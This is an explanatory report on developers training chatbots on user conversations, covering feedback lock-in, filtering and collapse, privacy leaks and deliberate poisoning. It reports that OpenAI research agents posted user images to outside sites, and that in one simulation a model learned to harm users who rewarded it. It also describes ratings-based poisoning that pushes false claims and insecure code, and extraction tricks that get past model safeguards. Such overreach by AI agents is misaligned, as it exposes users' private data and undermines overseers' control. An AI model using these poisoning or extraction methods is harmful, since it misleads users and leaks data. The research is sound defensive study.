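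Even users' messages may reflect earlier models, because people learn from chatbots. Someone who reads in a chatbot's reply that a smaller population would benefit young people may repeat the argument in a later chat. If the developer trains a new model on that chat, the model may learn to treat the argument as independent evidence, even though it came from an earlier model.

Qiu and colleagues call the possible result "lock-in", a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and hard to dislodge. In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate the same unknown number. People make their own observations and also listen to the AI, which has learned from them. Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI. The group settles on a false answer if:

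(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left side measures how much confidence returns after a trip from the AI to everyone and back. With 100 people and both trust values at 0.05, it is 0.25, so the returning confidence fades and the group learns the truth from new observations. With both at 0.2, it is 4, and each trip amplifies confidence the group has already counted. A large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in, because people may trust each source less as a group grows. The mathematical model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of people.

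The researchers then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played people with different opinions. Another copy played an expert that summarised the group's views and presented the summary to the group. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The model's weights never changed, and the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert, so the simulation illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

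Qiu and colleagues used about 838,000 WildChat conversations to measure the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in real users' messages around three dates when the site switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. By their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other factors, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

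Over the whole year, variety in these ideas fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers don't know why variety fell after the switches, and acknowledge that something else could have changed at the same time. A new version may, for example, attract different tasks or respond in a different style. The researchers suggest that AI companies run randomised trials, which could separate the effect of a new model from changes in who uses it and why.

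## When does selection by users improve later versions?

In many experiments on model collapse, researchers train each model on everything its predecessor wrote. Real logs also record which answers users kept and which they rejected. A developer that trains the next version only on the kept answers gives it better material than the old version usually produced. The improvement depends largely on how many bad answers users keep.

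Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are good. Out of 1,000 answers, two filters would keep the following:

| Filter | Good answers kept | Bad answers kept | Good share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Accepts 90% of good and 10% of bad answers | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Accepts 90% of good and 60% of bad answers | 180 | 480 | 27% |

Both filters recognise good answers equally well. The second is much worse because there are four bad answers for every good one, so accepting too many of them swamps the rest. In terms of odds:

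odds of good after filtering = odds before × (share of good kept / share of bad kept)

The first filter multiplies the odds that an answer is good by 9, and the second by 1.5. If the next version's answers were exactly as good as its training data, a second round would raise the share of good answers from 69% to 95% with the first filter, and from 27% to 36% with the second. A filter that accepts bad answers more often than good ones makes each version worse than the last.

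### How accurate must the filter be?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculate a threshold for a simple case, in which one model labels examples yes or no and another learns from the labels that pass a filter. Let p be the share of wrong labels, φ the share of right labels the filter keeps, and ψ the share of wrong ones it keeps. With unlimited data, the new model is always right if:

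p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

If p is above that threshold, the new model is always wrong. In the example above, p is 0.8, so the first filter, with a threshold of 0.9, succeeds, and the second, with a threshold of 0.6, fails. In other words, more than half of the kept labels must be right. The switch is abrupt because there are only two possible labels and unlimited data, so the new model always gives the more common one. A chatbot can be wrong in many ways, and its quality would probably change more gradually.

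Filtering a model's answers is useful only if some of them are good. Feng and colleagues trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, a standard problem in linear algebra. Its ordinary answer was accurate to within 1% on 20.2% of problems. When it produced 50 candidates per problem, at least one met that standard on 60.4% of problems, but the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability did so on only 19.2%. A user's choice can help when the model produces a good answer but its own probabilities don't identify it.

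A more capable judge doesn't always select better training data. In one experiment, selecting news summaries written by Llama 2 gave worse results with the newer Llama 3 as the judge than with Llama 2 itself.

### Five generations of planning models

*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested selection over several generations. The researchers gave Qwen3 4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, 1,000 puzzles in each of three areas: rearranging stacks of blocks, scheduling the work of Mars rovers, and pushing boxes through a maze (Sokoban). A program standing in for users checked every plan, and the researchers kept only the shortest valid one for each puzzle. They trained the next generation on the best plans from all generations so far, then repeated the process.

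| Puzzles solved out of 1,000 | Original model | Generation 1 | Generation 3 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52 | 110 | 149 | 154 |
| Rovers | 41 | 131 | 207 | 206 |
| Sokoban | 33 | 58 | 80 | 97 |

The fifth generation solved more than twice as many puzzles as the original model in every area, and five times as many in the rover puzzles. It also found longer plans. In the block puzzles, most of the original model's plans had 20 steps or fewer, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35.

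Selection accounts for most of the gain. When the researchers trained on both valid and invalid block plans, the fifth generation solved 79 puzzles, compared with 154 when they trained only on valid plans, even though it had 4,017 training examples rather than 356. The small improvement without selection probably came from practice with the required plan format.

The researchers tested each generation on the same puzzles that had supplied its training data, so the results don't show how well it would do on new puzzles. The fifth generation hadn't simply memorised the answers, since it had trained on valid plans for 356 block puzzles but solved 154 on average. The checking program also never made a mistake. The nearest equivalent in a real product is probably code that has to pass thorough tests, and most chatbot answers have no such check.

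Corrêa and colleagues ran the loop for up to ten generations and saw no sign of collapse. They don't know whether selection prevents collapse or only delays it.

### A reward that nobody wrote down

The same paper proves that training on selected answers is a form of reinforcement learning. In REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods, the update is an average over the model's answers of:

reward × the change in weights that makes the answer more likely

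If a kept answer has a reward of 1 and a discarded one a reward of 0, the discarded answers add nothing to the average update. The average update is therefore the average change over the kept answers, multiplied by the share of answers that users kept. Supervised fine-tuning on the kept answers moves the weights in the same direction, but further at the same learning rate.

The proof also covers answers from earlier versions. The effective reward for such an answer grows with the ratio of the old version's probability of writing it to the current model's. An answer that the old version wrote four times as often as the current model does gets a large reward, so training on old logs can bring back behaviors that the model had lost.

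Corrêa and colleagues consider this a safety risk. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer chooses the reward and can inspect it and add safety rules. When users select the answers, the reward is whatever makes people keep or share them, and the developer may not know what that is. That reward could push the weights in the opposite direction to safety training. For example, people who ask a chatbot for something dangerous may post the answer online if it complies and delete the chat if it refuses. A model trained on the posted answers would learn to comply, even though nobody intended it to. They also warn that a judge's biases could accumulate over generations.

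This is an argument, not an experimental result, because solving puzzles didn't conflict with safety training. It applies most strongly to answers that return through the web, where a developer sees only what people chose to post. The paper's example is GPT-3.5, which learned from web text that included GPT-3 outputs people had selected. A developer that trains on its own logs can also see the rejected answers, and can add refusals as Shopify did. But it can still miss a reward that it didn't specify. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a model learned to harm the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so, and standard tests didn't reveal the change.

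### What selection maximises, and what it loses

Even when users choose well, repeated selection can reduce variety. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study a loop in which a model produces K outputs, a user picks one, and the next model learns only from the picks. Their example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four images for each request. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the images people chose to enlarge.

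Ferbach and colleagues assume that the chance a user picks an output is proportional to e^r, where r is how much people like it. They prove that the average of e^r rises in every round until it reaches the highest level available in the first model's output. The more the outputs differ in popularity, the larger the guaranteed rise. In the end, only the most popular outputs remain, and if several are tied, they keep their original proportions relative to one another.

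When K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of every output by e^r, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After t rounds, the result is the same as reinforcement learning with a penalty of weight β = 1/t for departing from the original model. The penalty therefore gets weaker with every version, even though nobody has decided to weaken it.

Suppose a chatbot writes birthday poems in three styles, each a third of the time. People like rhymes best (r = 1), limericks almost as much (0.9) and free verse least (0.5).

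| Rounds of selection | Rhymes | Limericks | Free verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 10 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 99% | 0.7% | almost 0% |

People still like limericks nearly as much as rhymes after 50 rounds, but the chatbot has almost stopped writing them.

The researchers saw this happen with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. When they favoured images that resembled planes, the generator soon produced almost nothing else. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports a similar drift towards planes.

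In another test, Ferbach and colleagues favoured images that a classifier recognised with confidence, whatever their category. The categories still became unequal in size, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A developer that selects for clear, confident answers could likewise unintentionally lose some subjects from its training data.

Adding original data in every round limits the loss. The theory guarantees that the model stays within a fixed distance of that data if the selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of outputs users choose from. If they choose from four, the limit is a quarter. In the CIFAR-10 test, with one third selected images and two thirds real ones, the categories stayed roughly equally common and the average reward still rose.

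In a real flywheel, the developer selects too. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, add a developer that chooses what to train on before the public chooses what to keep. The long-run result depends on their favourite outputs:

- If they have the same favourites, only those survive.
- If some of their favourites coincide, only the shared ones survive.
- If they have no favourites in common, the developer's survive, and the public can only narrow them down.

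Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two sides' favourites differ, this kind of selection can't at once preserve both sides' favourites, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from any starting point. They assume that preferences never change and that the original data shrink to a negligible share.

The developer's advantage also seems to depend on the assumption that each new model exactly copies the developer's selection. If the public's selection shaped the next model just as directly, the two rewards would add up when K is large, and the outputs with the highest total would survive. A tax answer that is both accurate and friendly could then outlast the blunt answer the developer likes best and the flattering one users like best.

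### When the judge is slightly wrong

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove for a simple statistical model that repeated training on the outputs a judge accepts brings the model to what the judge believes, even when that differs from the truth. A stricter judge gets it there faster but doesn't change where it ends up.

This can look like success at first. Suppose the ideal answer to some question has 200 words, users prefer 260, and the chatbot starts at 20. If each round halves the distance to users' preference, the lengths and errors are:

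| Round | Length | Distance from users' preference | Distance from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 240 | 180 |
| 1 | 140 | 120 | 60 |
| 2 | 200 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 230 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 245 | 15 | 45 |

The answers get worse after the second round, but users like each version better than the last, so a developer that measures only approval would have no reason to stop.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the best 10% of its own output, as chosen by a judge model. When the judge was trained on 60,000 real digits, the generator's error score fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker judges, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. The gain was possible because the judge was trained on real digits that the generator wasn't. Similarly, a chatbot can learn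 something new from users' choices only if the users know something it hasn't already learned.

### Which judge worked best over 127 simulated lives?

Kongsilp compared different judges over much longer periods. Each "life" was one run of a small Qwen3 model (0.6 or 1.7 billion weights) lasting from 14 days to a year. In most runs, the model attempted 30 tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A simulated customer reacted to each attempt, and a judge decided which attempts the model would train on that night. The table shows average scores out of 100 on separate test tasks, on which models started at about 13.

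| Judge | Score on day 14 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 63 | Rose within a week and stayed there |
| Customer's verdict, read without error | 42 | Three runs did well and two barely learned |
| The model itself | 27 | Rose to 55 by day 7, then fell |
| The model itself, with the customer's words | 23 | Rose to 45 by day 7, then fell |
| No training | 14 | Stayed near the start |
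| Separate reader, version 1 | 40 | Four of five runs did well |
| Separate reader, version 2 | 23 | Three of five runs collapsed |
| Separate reader, version 3 | 45 | One of five runs collapsed, and the rest faded later |

The separate reader was a second small model that judged only the customer's reaction and never changed during a run. Versions 2 and 3 faced more realistic customers than the other judges in the table, so the scores aren't all directly comparable.

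When the model judged itself, its scores fell and did not recover with more time. In five runs of one year each, where the model judged itself with the help of the customer's words, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. A model trained on true outcomes scored 61 at the end of the year.

Version 2 of the reader wrongly scored politeness as approval. For example, it gave the top score to a conversation in which the model bought nothing and the customer left with the words "thank you so much for trying to help me!" In each of the three runs that collapsed, the first night's training included one to three such failures.

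Version 3 first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints misread as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. It also rejected more genuine approval, so the model got about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when lessons were selected by true outcome. By day 60, the four surviving runs' scores had fallen from 53–60 to 9–22, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why. A run that used true outcomes but only two lessons a day would show whether having so few lessons was the cause.

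Among the 97 two-week runs in which the model learned anything, those with a larger share of failed attempts in their lessons usually had lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can supply only failures. It also comes mostly from differences between judges, and it was weak among the self-judged runs alone.

The first night offers a fairer test, because all runs started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a separate reader learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven collapsed, while none of the other 13 did. The filter example helps explain why early mistakes are so dangerous. If a filter accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, the resulting data is 69% good when the model succeeds 20% of the time, but 93% good when it succeeds 60% of the time. The judge's selections are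 therefore least reliable when the model is at its worst, so a model that gets worse also has worse data to learn from the next night.

These results call for caution because Kongsilp, the paper's only author, also designed the simulated shoppers. He built version 3 after seeing version 2 fail, and its instructions included an example almost identical to the failure. The models mostly learned to complete purchases, which matched the requests no better than before. Larger models may be better at judging themselves, and real customers may be politer or ruder than the simulated ones. But Kongsilp has published the data and code, so others can check the work.

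### When customers thank the agent for a failure

Kongsilp's last experiment used simulated customers he hadn't designed. In τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Google's Gemini 3 Flash played customers who wanted to change bookings or orders. They saw the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had made the change. One customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer called the result perfect and left.

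Version 3 of the reader interpreted such thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it selected were failures. After 30 days, the three models with 1.7 billion weights solved 4% of the test tasks, down from 23%. On airline tasks, they fell from 25% to 2%. The smaller models fell less, from 21% to 15%.

Before any training, the reader had detected approval after 6% of successful airline conversations and 30% of failed ones. At those rates, if a quarter of all attempts succeed, only about 6% of the conversations selected for approval will be successes. This may be partly because some airline requests should be refused, and customers have little reason to be grateful for a refusal. In retail, the reader detected approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures, so the same filter would have improved the data.

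The larger models also got worse when trained only on real successes, falling from 23% to 13% overall. About three quarters of what they trained on came from airline tasks, where they improved. Their scores on telecom tasks, which they never trained on, fell from 32% to 10%. With only three runs per condition, the overall gap between 13% and 4% could be due to chance, and Kongsilp didn't run an untrained model for comparison.

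He recommends training on a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and balancing the lessons across skills. He also suggests using what people do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking. A customer who thanked the agent for cancelling a flight may find out weeks later that the booking still exists, and by then the developer may have trained several new versions using the thanks as positive feedback.

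## Can the loop expose private information?

A developer that trains on conversations can expose private information in three ways. For example, the bookkeeper's payment reminder names a client and mentions his chemotherapy. A model trained on that chat might repeat his details to a stranger. Even if no model does, the stored chat might reach people or systems that shouldn't have it. Or someone might read a copy with his name removed and still identify him from his bakery and his village.

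Researchers have most closely studied models' recall of training data. But a Korean chatbot in 2021 and OpenAI's research agents in 2026 both exposed users' material from stored copies.

### How a model memorises a phone number

A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce the passage from its weights alone. With most text, training can lower the loss by teaching the model general patterns, such as grammar or the usual layout of a letter. But no pattern predicts the digits of a phone number. If a model gives each of nine digits a probability of 1/10, its loss on the number is 9 × log 10, or about 20.7. To reduce the loss much further, it has to learn those particular digits.

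Repetition raises the risk because each copy pushes the weights in the same direction. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once.

Rare wording adds to the risk. "The alarm code for the Hillside bakery is" may have only one ending in the whole training set, so the model is more likely to reproduce that ending than any one of the thousands of numbers that may follow "my phone number is".

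Chat logs contain repetition that is easy to overlook. Some people paste the same email signature into every chat. A developer may also turn one long conversation into 20 training examples, each including all the earlier messages, so a phone number in the first message appears 20 times. The repetition matters less if the developer calculates the loss only on the assistant's words, but assistants often repeat users' details, such as at the end of a letter.

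### Measuring memorisation

Researchers can test for memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues word for word. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) used this test in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* and found that larger models memorised more. A model with 6 billion weights completed 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens, and 65% when given 450. The researchers had deliberately included many repeated passages, so these aren't rates for ordinary text.

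Another test uses an invented secret. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues added random numbers to the training data, then ranked every possible number by the probability the model gave it:

exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank of the real one)

A nine-digit code has a billion possible values. The exposure is about 30 if the model ranks the real code first, 20 if it ranks it 1,000th, and 1 if it ranks it halfway down the list. A developer can plant different codes once, ten times and 100 times to see how much repetition its model needs to memorise them, without risking anyone's real data. The test shows what the model has stored, but a stranger would still need the right prompt to extract it.

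Commercial chatbots can still reproduce long passages of their training text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues got around Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. GPT-4.1 produced about 4% before refusing to continue. Newer models have since replaced both.

These results don't show that strangers can extract private chats, because a famous novel appears many times online, while a chat may appear only once in the training data. Outsiders also can't test this properly, because they don't have the chat logs to compare with a model's answers. The OIPC, the privacy regulator of British Columbia, Canada, lists interactions with ChatGPT among the sources of OpenAI's training data but says the public internet supplied the vast majority. Any one chat is therefore a tiny part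 of the total, but that doesn't protect a distinctive secret that someone has pasted into 50 chats.

### Iruda and the private messages

The South Korean company ScatterLab launched Iruda, a chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old student, in December 2020. Users soon reported that it was producing what looked like real people's names and addresses, and the company withdrew it in January 2021.

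ScatterLab had built Iruda from private messages sent through KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging service. The company had collected them through earlier apps, including Science of Love, where people uploaded chats with a partner to have the relationship analyzed.

In April 2021, Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that ScatterLab had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 app users without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. The other people in those conversations may never have used the apps. The apps' privacy policies mentioned developing new services, and ScatterLab treated logging in as agreement. The commission ruled that users couldn't have expected this to include training a chatbot, so they hadn't properly consented. It fined the company 103.3 million won (about $93,000) for this and other violations.

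Iruda chose its replies from a store of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. If it sent someone a real address, the address therefore probably came from a stored message, not from the model's weights. That kind of leak is easier to fix because the company can delete the sentence from the store.

### The 53 images posted by OpenAI's agents

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its research environment had sent training and test data to outside services. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes the company as reporting "53 instances to date where user-provided images were posted to image-hosting sites". The links weren't publicly listed, but the images were outside OpenAI's control. OpenAI called this "not an appropriate use of this data".

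The agents leaked stored images by passing them to other websites, and no model recreated the images from its weights. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, explains that the agents had access to the images because OpenAI uses consumers' data for part of its training. Gulf News points out that this wasn't a conventional hack, since no outsider broke in.

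Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI separates the data from users' accounts, then runs a version of its Privacy Filter to remove names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI told Reuters that it also removes metadata, which for a photo can include where it was taken. But three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that some identifying details might remain and that the data might leak while a model was working. They were describing a general risk and did not say what was in these images.

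Pictures are especially hard to de-identify. A photo can show a face, a number plate or an envelope with an address on it. Software can blur the face and read the envelope, but Data Privacy and Security Insider describes the Privacy Filter that OpenAI released in April 2026 as a tool for finding and masking sensitive information in text. News reports on the leak don't explain how OpenAI's own version of the filter treats images.

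OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated. Digital Trends saw no indication that they contained identifying information, but OpenAI has disclosed so little about them that this isn't very reassuring.

OpenAI said it couldn't notify the people affected because its "technical approach and privacy policy" prevented it from "reassociating" the images with the users who had supplied them, PetaPixel reported. Separating the images from user accounts was meant to protect these users, but it also kept OpenAI from telling them about the leak. A neighbour could still recognise a face without OpenAI's account records. The company also wouldn't explain how it knew that the images came from users. A label on the dataset could have shown that without identifying anyone.

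News reports describe the users' permission differently. *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* (Mills, 2026) says they hadn't opted out of training. *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error*, an AFP story in The Straits Times, says they had "authorised" it. ChatGPT's training setting is on by default, so some users may never have looked at it.

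The number of people affected is also uncertain. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) notes that the 53 cases could mean 53 images or 53 users with several images each. The article calls the leak OpenAI's first known security incident to affect user data, but a bug had already exposed chat titles in March 2023. Mills more precisely calls it the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

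The leaks happened before OpenAI strengthened the security of its research environment in August 2026, but the company wouldn't say when the agents had posted the images. By the time of the announcement, hosting companies had removed most of the images, and OpenAI was trying to get the rest taken down. Taking them down wouldn't remove copies people had already saved. OpenAI expects its wider review of agents' activity to take months, and it may find more cases.

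Chats can also leak in ways unrelated to training. *ChatGPT Leaks* (Dissent, 2025) describes how thousands of ChatGPT conversations became public through a sharing option that let search engines find them. Training adds to the risk because the developer makes more copies of the data and gives more systems, and sometimes human reviewers, access to it.

### Working out who wrote a chat

Removing a name doesn't help much if the remaining details fit only one person. Suppose the bookkeeper's client is the only baker in a village of 2,000 people. Anyone who knows the village can identify him from the chat and learn about his illness. A filter could replace the village with the county and the bakery with "a shop". But if someone asks a chatbot how to price bread in a small village, those details are part of the question, and removing them makes the example less useful.

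People can be identified from what they type even when their names are removed. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters from The New York Times identified one woman in Georgia from her searches, which included her town and people who shared her surname. Separating chats from accounts, as OpenAI does, makes it harder to link one person's chats, but a single long conversation can contain as many clues.

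AI tools have made this detective work easier. Anthropic published a set of interviews conducted by an AI interviewer, with identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li used models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications, which revealed the likely authors. Scientists are easier to trace than most people because they publish under their own names. Still, de-identification that protects people from being recognized by a human reader may not protect them from a model that can search the web.

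### What the defences cost

Filtering is the most direct defence, but even a good filter misses many private details at this scale. If 10 million chats each contain one phone number and a filter finds 99% of them, 100,000 remain. A stricter filter would find more but would also remove more harmless text.

*The Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering some people's details out of the training data could lead a model to reproduce other people's details that it hadn't revealed before. A developer therefore needs to repeat its tests after removing data, even if it has added none.

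**Removing duplicates** takes comparatively few resources and usually improves the model by reducing the training time spent on repeated text. It works best against exact copies. If someone mentions the same alarm code in ten differently worded chats, a filter that compares whole conversations will probably keep all ten. It also can't stop the model from memorising a secret that appears only once.

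**Differential privacy** offers a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer limits how much each record can contribute to an update, then adds random noise. For any possible result of training:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

Here ε limits the influence of one record, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights released in 2025. With ε at 2, one record can make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ. Google found no memorised passages when it gave the model 50 tokens and checked the next 50. However, VaultGemma performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

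The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a person's secret appears in ten of these, the limit for all ten together uses 10ε, or 20. Since e²⁰ is about 485 million, that limit guarantees almost nothing. A chatbot developer could treat all of a user's chats as one record, but it would then need more noise or more users. Differential privacy also makes it harder to learn from rare cases, because a correction from a single user looks much like a single user's secret.

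**On-device training** keeps the original text on the user's phone or computer. Google has used a version of this for Gboard, its phone keyboard. Phones calculate changes to a shared model and send those changes instead of what people typed. The changes can still reveal some of the text, so the developer needs further protection, such as added noise. The largest chatbots don't fit on phones, and users already send their chats to the company's servers to get an answer. Kongsilp's design avoids sending even the changes, but then other users don't benefit from the training.

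Neither differential privacy nor removing duplicates would have prevented OpenAI's leak, because both leave stored files that an agent can copy. To prevent such a leak, a developer has to keep agents that can use the internet away from users' data, or block them from uploading anything. Such limits also hinder training, since agents learn some tasks by using real websites. Deleting the files soon after training would also reduce the risk, but the developer would lose data it might want for the next version.

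### Why deleting a chat doesn't change the model

If the bookkeeper deletes the chat containing the payment reminder before the developer assembles its training data, the chat can stay out of the next model. Once the developer has trained a model on the chat, deleting the stored copy doesn't change that model's weights.

The developer can't simply subtract the chat's contribution from the model. Each training step adjusts many weights slightly, and the next step starts from the adjusted weights, so every later change depends partly on the chat. The reliable remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before the chat entered training and repeat the later training without it. Doing this for each request would be very expensive for a large model.

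Researchers have developed cheaper methods, called unlearning, which train the model further to suppress the unwanted information, but the information can survive. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers stored the weights less precisely, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, that figure rose to 83%.

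OpenAI keeps information out of ChatGPT's answers when someone asks for its deletion, and it also trains its models to decline requests for certain private information. This training is useful, but an unusual prompt can get around it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and sometimes produced passages from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 of these passages for about $200.

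A deleted chat can still affect later versions of a model. If the developer continues training from the latest checkpoint, as Cursor does with Composer, some of the chat's effect can remain. The direct effect disappears if the developer starts again from a base model that never trained on the chat and leaves the chat out of the new training data. Even then, an old model's answers can carry information from the chat into that data.

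## Can users corrupt the loop on purpose?

In March 2016, Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, then switched it off within 24 hours because it had begun to post racist messages and deny the Holocaust. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft suspended the account. Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to the BBC's *Tay*.

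Tay may not have been a case of data poisoning, in which people deliberately supply data so that a model trained on it misbehaves, because its weights may not have changed. *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (The Hacker News, 2016) reports that users got some of the tweets by asking Tay to repeat their words, which requires no training. Tay wrote others itself, but it could have drawn on the current conversation, stored messages or text it had learned before launch.

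Tay isn't a confirmed case of users changing a model's weights. Microsoft didn't disclose the flaw when it apologised, and its other statements are ambiguous. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson said that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which could describe manipulative prompts as easily as training. IBTimes UK quotes Tay's website as saying that Tay would get smarter, and the experience more personalised, the more people chatted with it, but that may mean only that Tay remembered each user.

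### What attackers and developers control

An attacker with an ordinary account can choose prompts, ratings and follow-up messages, and may open more accounts. The model still writes the answers, and the developer decides which chats to sample, which to filter out and how much weight to give the rest.

Suppose an attacker rates 1,000 answers. If the developer samples 2% of rated chats and its filters remove three quarters of the attacker's chats, about five enter training. If ratings are scarce and the developer uses every rated chat that passes the filters, 250 enter training. Scarcity also increases the attacker's share of the ratings. Honest users would have to exchange about 170,000 messages and answers with an assistant to produce 1,000 ratings at the rate Nam and colleagues found among programmers at Google.

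Attackers can't easily predict how their ratings will affect the trained model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that a choice between two answers affects the model less directly than a numerical reward would.

People may also try to steer a model without wanting to break it. For example, a shop owner might want a chatbot to recommend her products. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who understand how a developer combines feedback may adapt their answers to influence the result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that someone who slightly prefers one kind of answer can gain influence by choosing it more consistently than they would if they answered honestly.

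### Can one user's ratings change what everyone is told?

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who could only write prompts and rate answers. The attacker got the model to give a false answer some of the time, then rated the false answers up and the true ones down. The researchers mixed 200 of these examples with 1,800 from a public dataset, which stood in for ordinary users' feedback. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on this mix using KTO, then tested the model without the attacker's prompts.

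In one test, the model had to choose between two statements, such as a true and a false one about an invented animal. In the other, it answered freely.

| What the attacker promoted | Choice between two options | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about an invented animal | Rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts | Little effect |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | Little effect |
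| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% of solutions were insecure |

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer that checked only such scores could miss the attack.

The forced choices make the attack look more powerful than it was. Picking the false option 51% of the time is about what chance would produce, so the model may have lost its preference for the true answer without gaining one for the false answer. When it could answer freely, it usually reverted to its earlier answer. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code is the more worrying result, probably because the model could already write it and the attack only had to make it do so more often.

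Adding honest feedback didn't weaken the attack much. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suspect that the poisoned examples all shift the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones, being about different subjects, do little to counteract them. If so, obscure subjects, such as a particular village's bakery, are the most vulnerable, because hardly any other users rate answers about them.

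The experiment differed greatly from the training of a commercial product. All 200 poisoned examples entered training, and nothing limited how much one user could contribute. Meta's pipeline for its character models removes near-duplicate prompts, so it might have discarded many of the poisoned examples. A developer that has its current model write new answers to logged prompts wouldn't train directly on the false answers. Hillel and colleagues confirmed that GPT-5 would also produce the false answers when prompted, but they didn't train it. They acknowledge that commercial safeguards may work against the attack, and contacted major providers about it.

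The training method matters too. When the researchers repeated the test with DPO, they reported an 11% effect in the forced choices and false claims in 5% of free answers. This is much weaker than the KTO result, though they call the two comparable.

### How many poisoned documents are enough?

An attacker who can write the training text has a much easier job. When the researchers in the same study put the false claims directly into the training data as approved answers, the model chose the false option in 97% of forced choices and repeated the claim in 93% of free answers.

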